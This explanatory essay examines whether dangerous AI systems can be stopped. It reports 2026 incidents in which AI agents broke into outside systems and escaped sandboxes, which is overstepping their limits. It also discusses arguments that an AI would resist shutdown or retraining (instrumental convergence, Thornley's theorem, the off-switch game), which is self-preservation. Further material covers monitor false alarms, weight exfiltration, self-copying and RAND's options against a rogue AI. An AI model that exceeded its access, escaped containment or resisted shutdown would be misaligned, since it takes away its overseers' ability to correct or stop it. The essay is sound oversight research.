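The staff who let the agents continue on 27 June had an alarm but misjudged it. Such mistakes are common wherever real dangers are rare. Suppose a company runs a million AI tasks a day, and in ten of them an agent does something dangerous. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand will raise about 1,010 alarms. Only about one in a hundred will be real, and someone who has dismissed ninety-nine false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

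In June the agents kept running because nobody had shown that they were dangerous. OpenAI has since changed what staff are expected to do when they are unsure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

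In 1925, Yandell Henderson similarly argued that the makers of leaded petrol should have to prove it harmless. The precaution is expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the monitored computing. It still relies on the judgment of the company's own employees, who may be under pressure to dismiss an alarm as false.

### Days and weeks instead of decades

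Another incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its developer told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident and at least ten days after learning of it in August. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

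These delays are much shorter than those for lead and asbestos, where decades passed between the first warnings and effective rules. Both substances injured people slowly, and doctors had to gather evidence from thousands of bodies. Computers keep records of what programs do, so investigators could reconstruct the July attack almost hour by hour.

But software acts much faster than a slow poison. OpenAI took more than sixteen times as long to identify its agents as the agents took to carry out much of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, found that more than 1,000 agents had been in contact with one another and that over 700 took part. Working around the clock for nine days, 1,000 agents would put in 216,000 hours, about as much as 120 people work in a year.

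Delay also let later agents build on what earlier ones had done, a risk that lead dust did not pose while Kehoe and Patterson argued about it. On 19 July, while OpenAI was still investigating, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to take control of the same internal service again.

The July attack is only weak evidence about an AI that wanted to take power, because these agents were trying to do well in a test. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says they were running with limited protections, unlike the products OpenAI sells, and does not treat them as evidence that rogue AI is about to take over. Hugging Face had also stopped the intruders before OpenAI knew about them, so nine days was soon enough. A more capable system that tried to avoid detection could go unnoticed for longer and be harder to stop.

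### What stopped in 2026

AI developers stopped quite a lot in 2026, though very little of it was in use by customers.

| Month | What stopped | For how long | What kept running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by government order | 19 days for Fable 5, longer for most users of Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
| July | The research models mainly behind the Hugging Face attack | At least a month | OpenAI's products, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
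| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and products |
| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its products |
| September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Its products |
| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version |

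After the attack, OpenAI ended the hacking test on 20 July and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July. Six days later it found one more version still running. It then encrypted the weights and restricted access to them rather than deleting them. No customer had used these models, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI kept it on sale. The company had a reasonable argument for this, since in later tests a model working under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could be more than 100 times less likely to break into the systems around it. But OpenAI would also have lost customers by withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not true of the other models involved.

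On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, the company said it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

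OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use software tools. It then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several, including previously unknown flaws.

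OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, but announced this only on 23 October. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

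OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This decision was more expensive than retiring a research prototype because OpenAI had expected to sell the model. But nobody outside the company depended on it yet, so no users could protest as they did over GPT-4o.

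### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, months before any of these pauses, Anthropic removed a promise from its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company faces much the same problem as the two countries that each do better by burning fossil fuels whatever the other does. If it stops alone, it loses business and a rival may build the dangerous system anyway.

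The August pause shows that Anthropic can still stop some of its work without having promised to. But a promise matters most when stopping is expensive, and the new policy doesn't require the company to stop in that case. In a closer race, any developer is less likely to have a significant lead, and all of them are more tempted to neglect safety.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers lost only one product on the list, and that was one a government had ordered a company to restrict. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that had fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the technology site All Things How. The Geek's *Claude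 Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian report, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. This let the model find certain software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government was therefore worried about people misusing the model, and had no evidence that Fable 5 was pursuing aims of its own.

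The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who started a new session got an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Existing sessions ended with an error, and software calling Fable 5 directly stopped working until its developers chose another model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

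Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and they had a substitute that was nearly as good. The suspension still worried people outside the United States. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, raised the question of technological sovereignty in response. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports a warning from Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst, that renting computing from several cloud companies does not protect a business from an order to the model's developer.

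Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasons. It said that other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that withdrawing a model for every such trick would make it very hard for anyone to release one. It added a filter rather than retraining Fable 5. The filter blocks the trick in more than 99 per cent of tests, but it also blocks more legitimate programming work. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the work as ensuring that the model had "alignment" with American interests, which is different from doing what its developers intend.

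The case shows that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within hours if one company runs it and obeys. Such an order can also be blunt. Officials acted on evidence that the developer considered trivial, and customers in countries with no say in the decision lost access to the model too.

### Who has the legal power?

The United States used an export law because no law on dangerous AI let it order a shutdown directly. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but a company that could check its users' nationality might comply and still serve Americans. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, the House bill, would create a more direct power to issue emergency orders. Officials can also ask companies to restrict a model, and that month they asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,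 2026).

The European Union has a more explicit power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the model could go on running elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so, as Constantin notes, the rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for most of the July attack. This gap is serious because a developer's unreleased models are its newest and least understood.

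American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law expressly gives officials the power to shut down a model.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required an off switch for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to promptly shut down such a model, its training and any modified versions under their control, and would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would have let the developer decide when to use the switch, and would not have required anyone to recall copies that other people controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that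 it singled out models by size and cost when a smaller model in a sensitive role might be just as dangerous.

The latest American measure is a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor might notice a danger that staff had missed, but nobody can use the accord to force a company to stop.

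### Could people keep catching dangerous AIs?

*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. Scientists might never build it, governments might ban it, it might have no wish to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wished to. Only one of the four has to work. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 to the power of four, or 6.25 per cent. The argument that someone can just pull the plug is more fragile, because it fails if any of its five premises fails.

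Two of these routes involve stopping an AI. Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful about detecting and disabling a dangerous AI because every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human overseer, a monitoring program or the off switch itself. They want protection that lasts for thousands of years, and small risks add up over that time. If a safeguard has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one such failure is about 3 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 1,000.

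Better AI could also improve safeguards, so the yearly risk might keep falling. OpenAI already uses AI to watch its agents and to search for weaknesses in its defences. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety and danger will not increase at the same rate, and that a new ability may appear before anyone knows how to control it. They also expect developers who have a safe system to use the extra safety margin to build a more powerful one. In July, OpenAI's agents found flaws that its engineers had not known about, which fits the first worry quite well.

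Expecting a system to work for thousands of years is very demanding, though. Someone asking whether people could switch off a dangerous AI in the next few decades can accept a system that would probably fail within a millennium, especially if those decades give researchers time to find something better. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience supports a similar reply, but it works only if the failures are survivable, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt.

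### Would an accident lead to a ban?

The other route to stopping AI is a ban. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles to one: people disagree about the danger, powerful AI is tempting, and each developer or country fears that others will continue. An accident could reduce the disagreement by convincing people that the danger is real. It could also ease the fear that others will continue by giving rival governments something obvious to ban together, such as the ability that caused the accident. Many people call such an accident a warning shot.

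Cappelen and colleagues think three features of an accident affect whether it leads to a ban. A larger accident is more likely to bring about a ban but less likely to happen, and one that is too large would leave nobody to impose a ban. The AI must clearly have caused the accident. And people must not be able to blame human error or a fault that engineers can easily correct.

They give the example of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937, after which airlines gave up on airships. They also point to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway, so the airlines had a substitute. The effects of the nuclear accidents varied widely between countries. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China kept building new ones, and even the United States opened two in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen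 and colleagues admit that far greater harms, such as the more than a million deaths cars cause each year, have not led to bans. They add that none of their examples has shaped a technology for anything like a thousand years.

If this argument is right, preventing a small AI disaster could make a larger one possible. For example, a safety measure might stop an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody would then be frightened enough to halt development, and ten years later a stronger AI could get past the same measure and destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that campaigners prepare to make use of accidents and near misses when they happen. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because the accidents would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban.

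### What the 2026 incidents led to

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). AI agents clearly carried it out, so it had one of the three features. But it was small. The agents downloaded four private collections of code and obtained passwords and some internal data, and nobody is known to have been hurt. It also looked fixable, because OpenAI blamed weak isolation, missing monitors and impossible test questions, and set about correcting them.

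The response so far has been what Cappelen and colleagues would expect after a small accident with an apparent remedy. After each of the two escapes, OpenAI repaired its systems and paused some training, then resumed. According to Metz and Stone, some leaders in technology and government renewed their calls for curbs on AI. In August Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that voluntary promises were not enough and asked for rules that governments could enforce, but the White House accord a month later consisted of voluntary promises.

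The US government reacted more strongly to Fable 5, a model that might have helped people to hack, and forced its withdrawal in June. No government is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything after AI agents hacked a company in July. This is partly because foreigners could use Fable 5, whereas OpenAI had never released the research model and shut it down itself within days of announcing the attack. Officials may also find it easier to act against a familiar danger, such as foreign hackers, than against an AI that nobody told to attack.

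Three months is too short to conclude that accidents will never lead to a ban. The factory deaths of 1924 also had little effect at first, and Ethyl was selling its lead additive again within two years. Attention centred on the poisoned workers, whom better working practices could protect, while the slower harm to everyone else continued. OpenAI's repairs may likewise keep its agents off the internet without changing the tendency that made them look for a way out.

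## Could every copy of a dangerous AI be reached?

Someone who has decided to stop a dangerous model and has the authority to do it still has to find every computer running it and every file that someone else could use to restart it. How hard that is depends mainly on who has the weights.

### What a model needs to run

Running a model requires its weights, chips, electricity, and people to keep the machines working. The weights are the easiest part to copy. A model with a trillion weights, about as many as some of the largest open-weight models have, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second.

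Chips are harder to get. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the terabyte model needs eight of them. A server with eight H200s can run one instance of the model. It costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average use of eight American homes. Developers of closed models rarely publish how large those models are, and some models probably need more chips.

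Selling a model to millions of customers takes thousands of these servers, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Both require a large site, but someone who already has the weights can run a single copy in an ordinary office building.

### Weights that only the developer holds

An AI is easiest to shut down when its weights have never left the developer's control, because customers have no copy. This is why Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide within hours.

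The company still has to know where its own copies are, and OpenAI missed one when it shut down its research models in July. Ordinary work produces many copies because engineers save the weights at intervals during training, make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and keep backups in other buildings. A developer with an up-to-date list of these copies can shut a model down much faster than one that has to search for them.

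### Weights that other people hold

Some developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models in their own data centres. Both companies then have to cooperate in a shutdown, and perhaps two governments if the data centres are abroad. But the companies are known businesses that a court or ministry can contact.

Thieves and leakers are harder to find. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on a public forum that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already saved the files and kept sharing them. LLaMA was not dangerous, and Meta itself published the weights of its successor. But the leak shows that once many people have a file, any one of them can make it impossible to recall by leaking it.

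A government that stole weights would probably keep quiet about it. In a 2024 report for RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, and thought that developers could not yet keep out the most capable intelligence services. The size of the file helps protect it, because if a developer lets no more than one megabyte a second leave its servers, a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data. But a thief could halve the time by storing each weight less precisely, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee who can plug in a drive.

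### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page, but the copies people have already saved keep working, even without an internet connection. Similarly, a ban on asbestos sales left old asbestos roofs in place.

Developers cannot patch weaknesses in an open-weight model either, because they no longer host it, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and switch off any program that monitors it. If a developer found that its open-weight model was misaligned, it could publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch. Some users would never hear about it, and others would keep the old version because their products relied on it.

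Openness has benefits too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face could be sure that nobody would withdraw the model during the attack, but being unable to withdraw it would have been a serious problem if GLM-5.2 had been the dangerous model.

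The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models does not appear to cover open ones so far.

### How soon others would have the same capability

Even if a developer removes every copy of a closed model, someone else may soon publish an open-weight model that can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average.

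Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated repeats of the comparison. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

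If a developer withdrew the world's best model on the day of its release, we could therefore expect an open-weight model of similar ability about four to six months later. If the developer took three months to discover the danger, the open-weight model would be only one to three months away.

The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months.

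Hacking ability matters especially here, because an AI could use it to spread. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 can still do damage. It turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes had been published but before they had been sent to users.

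Models with the same abilities can have different aims. If the government fears that people will misuse an ability, as it did with Fable 5, withdrawing one model only delays the danger until another model has that ability. But if a model is misaligned because of a fault in its own training, withdrawing it can remove the danger permanently, even if other models catch up in ability. How long they take to catch up matters for misalignment mainly when several developers' methods produce the same fault.

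The lag might also grow if the leading companies stopped, because some developers train open-weight models partly on the answers of closed ones and would lose that material. But the amount of hardware needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why chips and data centres favour the plug

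Several companies design AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips, much as they cut off methaqualone at the factories that made the powder.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows where the site is and can usually disconnect it. Some sites have their own generators, so the authorities would also have to cut off their fuel supply.

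These controls would work well against a developer that wanted to train a replacement or serve millions of customers, but much less well against a few hidden copies. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and smugglers have taken some into China despite American export controls. A small operation might also be enough to do harm. If one server can run 50 agents at a time, twenty could run 1,000, about as many as were in contact with one another during OpenAI's July test. The twenty servers would need about 200 kilowatts, which a small factory might use.

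### Emergency stops

*If Anyone Builds It* proposes putting kill switches in AI chips and setting up monitoring and emergency shutdown procedures for every large data centre. It compares this with the way engineers design nuclear reactors for quick shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a cheap extra precaution that would not solve the problem alone, because there might be no warning shot, or people might respond badly to one.

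An emergency procedure for a data centre is the simpler of the two to introduce, because it needs no new chips. The operator and the authorities would agree in advance who can give the shutdown order and how staff confirm that it is genuine. They would also need to know which machines run the model. Otherwise they might have to cut power to the whole building, including machines that banks or hospitals rent there.

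A switch inside the chip could also stop smuggled or stolen hardware. If a chip needs a regular keep-alive signal, as Nitzberg suggested, it stops working when the signal ends, wherever it is. But this would work only for new chips, and the old ones would take years to wear out. A hacker or hostile government that controlled the signal could also shut down a country's computing.

Other countries may not accept such chips. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspicions that chips it sold to China contained hidden controls. Nvidia denied it, and the next month argued publicly that chips should not have kill switches because hackers could exploit them. The objection is reasonable, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. Designers could require several authorities to agree before a shutdown, which would make abuse harder but would also slow the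 response to a real emergency.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate certain systems safely, but they question how well this would work. The rule covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and does not apply yet. It would let one user stop one system, but not copies elsewhere.

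Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a treaty that would halt dangerous development but allow today's safe uses. Governments would track AI chips and monitor any group of them more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, an older relative of the H200. That threshold makes sense for preventing anyone from training new models, which takes far more chips. But the eight-chip server that runs the terabyte model would fall below it, so inspectors could miss a hidden copy of an existing model.

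### If an AI copied itself

An AI that spread without human help would have two of the properties Sourbut lists, robustness and expansionism. AISI found that the best models' success rate on simplified self-copying tasks rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025, but judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgment may be out of date.

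Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how long a clean-up can take. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many owners had not installed it. At its peak, the worm had infected up to 9 million computers, according to the security company Trend Micro.

Early in 2009, companies and researchers began taking over the internet addresses from which infected machines were supposed to fetch instructions. This left the worm's makers unable to control it, and they abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, which is doubtful because the methods differed, the number of infected machines halved only about every two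 years.

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues compared countries and found that the centres had made no visible difference. Infected machines seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows. Some internet providers may have decided that dealing with a disabled worm was not worth the trouble. In 2017 Trend Micro still ranked Conficker among the world's most common malicious programs.

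Defenders made the 2008 worm Conficker mostly harmless without reaching every copy, because the copies depended on outside instructions. An AI might not have that weakness, since each copy of the weights contains all of the model's abilities. Unlike Conficker, it could also change its methods after a setback.

The AI's size would make it harder to hide than a worm, though. Conficker was smaller than a typical photograph and ran unnoticed on home computers. The terabyte model is more than a million times larger and needs an expensive server, whose owner would probably notice someone else using it. People would also try much harder to remove an AI that was still doing harm. The comparison with worms will become more worrying if models small enough to run on ordinary computers become dangerous.

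### RAND's assessment of the last resorts

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes the AI is about to cause a catastrophe.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse may reach more than a million square kilometres, but it is strong over only about 100,000. Hitting a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, with strong pulses would therefore take about 150 explosions.

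Walls weaken the pulse, so the chips inside data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. People would then lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse may not be a viable option.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks someone could attempt in three ways:

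- **Routing:** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States.
- **Names:** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
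- **Cables:** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some.

Any of these would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but could also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces. None would remove the AI, so people would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet.

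The last option is to release another AI against the first. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Either program would damage infrastructure less than the other options, but it would have to break into other people's computers and might itself get out of control. Its owners could give it whole data centres, however, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are still speculative.

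Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential, and governments should plan and coordinate before one happens. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. To use them in time, a government would need to know in advance which sites could run the model, who could disconnect them, and whom to call about sites abroad.

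## Would an AI resist being switched off?

Finding every copy of a dangerous AI is not enough if the AI can prevent people from switching it off. None of the older products could resist removal. Asbestos, for example, had only people to defend it. An AI can have human defenders too, as OpenAI learned when it tried to retire GPT-4o. But an AI that can plan and use software might also act to keep itself running, because staying on may help it achieve its aims.

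An AI could resist being switched off without fearing death or having any feelings at all. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to resist because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Applied to shutdown, the argument has five steps:

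1. An AI has a goal that extends into the future, such as translating every book in a library.
2. In many situations it will achieve more of this goal if it is still running.
3. The same is true of most other goals, so staying on is a useful means to nearly all of them.
4. The more intelligent an AI is, the more likely it is to notice this.
5. Many intelligent AIs will therefore try to stay on, even if nobody gave them any wish to survive.

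Bostrom says only that such an AI would care about its survival "to some degree". The argument gives one reason for staying on, and other reasons could outweigh it. He also avoids Omohundro's word "drive", because people can have good practical reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any drive to do it.

An AI would have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular machine it runs on. Bostrom points out that software can easily make exact copies of itself, so losing one copy may matter little if others keep pursuing the same goal. On this reasoning, an AI might let people stop a single instance but resist retraining that would change its goal.

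In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found that such agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires, which partly supports Bostrom. But a leaning is much weaker than a determined effort, and developers do not choose an AI's aims at random.

### Thornley's theorem

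In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that an AI that meets some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when it has to give something up to do so.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press an AI's off button. The AI can leave the button alone, interfere so that the chance falls to 10 per cent, or try to press it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. If the AI values staying on at 10 and being off at 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5, interfering is worth 9 and trying to press it is worth 1. So the AI interferes, and would still do so if interfering lost it anything less than 4 in value. An AI that preferred being off would try to press the button.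 Under Thornley's conditions, an AI that prefers either being on or being off acts on that preference.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind this result. Five of them concern consistent choice:

- The AI's preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
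- It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
- It does not mind which of two results it gets if it is indifferent between them.
- It plans by first working out what it would do later.

The sixth assumption is that the AI cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Philosophers have challenged several of the first five assumptions, but the sixth matters most for shutdown, because a person who had promised to leave a button alone might care about keeping the promise itself.

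An AI has more reason to resist shutdown if it is patient, meaning that it values future gains almost as much as immediate ones. Suppose a running AI gains 1 unit of value each day. If it values each day half as much as the day before, staying on indefinitely is worth 2. If it values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, staying on is worth 100. If interfering with its shutdown makes the AI 40 percentage points more likely to stay on, interfering is worth 0.8 to the impatient AI and 40 to the patient one. Developers want AIs that can carry out long projects, which require the same patience that gives an AI more reason to avoid shutdown.

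### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) studied how to give an AI a reason to leave its off switch alone. They imagined an AI that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, a good plan goes ahead and a bad one does not. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, so the AI does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

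People make mistakes, though. Let e be the chance that the person stops a good plan or lets a bad one through. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the person errs more often than that, an AI that wants the best for them will bypass them. The limit is much stricter for a more confident AI. The table compares the AI in the example with one that thinks its plan has a 99 per cent chance of being good.

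| How often the person errs | Value of deferring, AI 90% sure | Value of deferring, AI 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| **Value of acting at once** | **7.0** | **9.7** |

The more confident AI stops deferring once the person errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes this is right, as with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But a wrongly confident AI ignores good advice for the same reason. Making the AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants can help, though it then does less for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

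This example uses a simple error rate, but human error can be modelled in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the AI's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In every version, the AI has a reason to preserve the switch only if the person's decision carries information about the plan, so that bad plans are more likely to be stopped than good ones.

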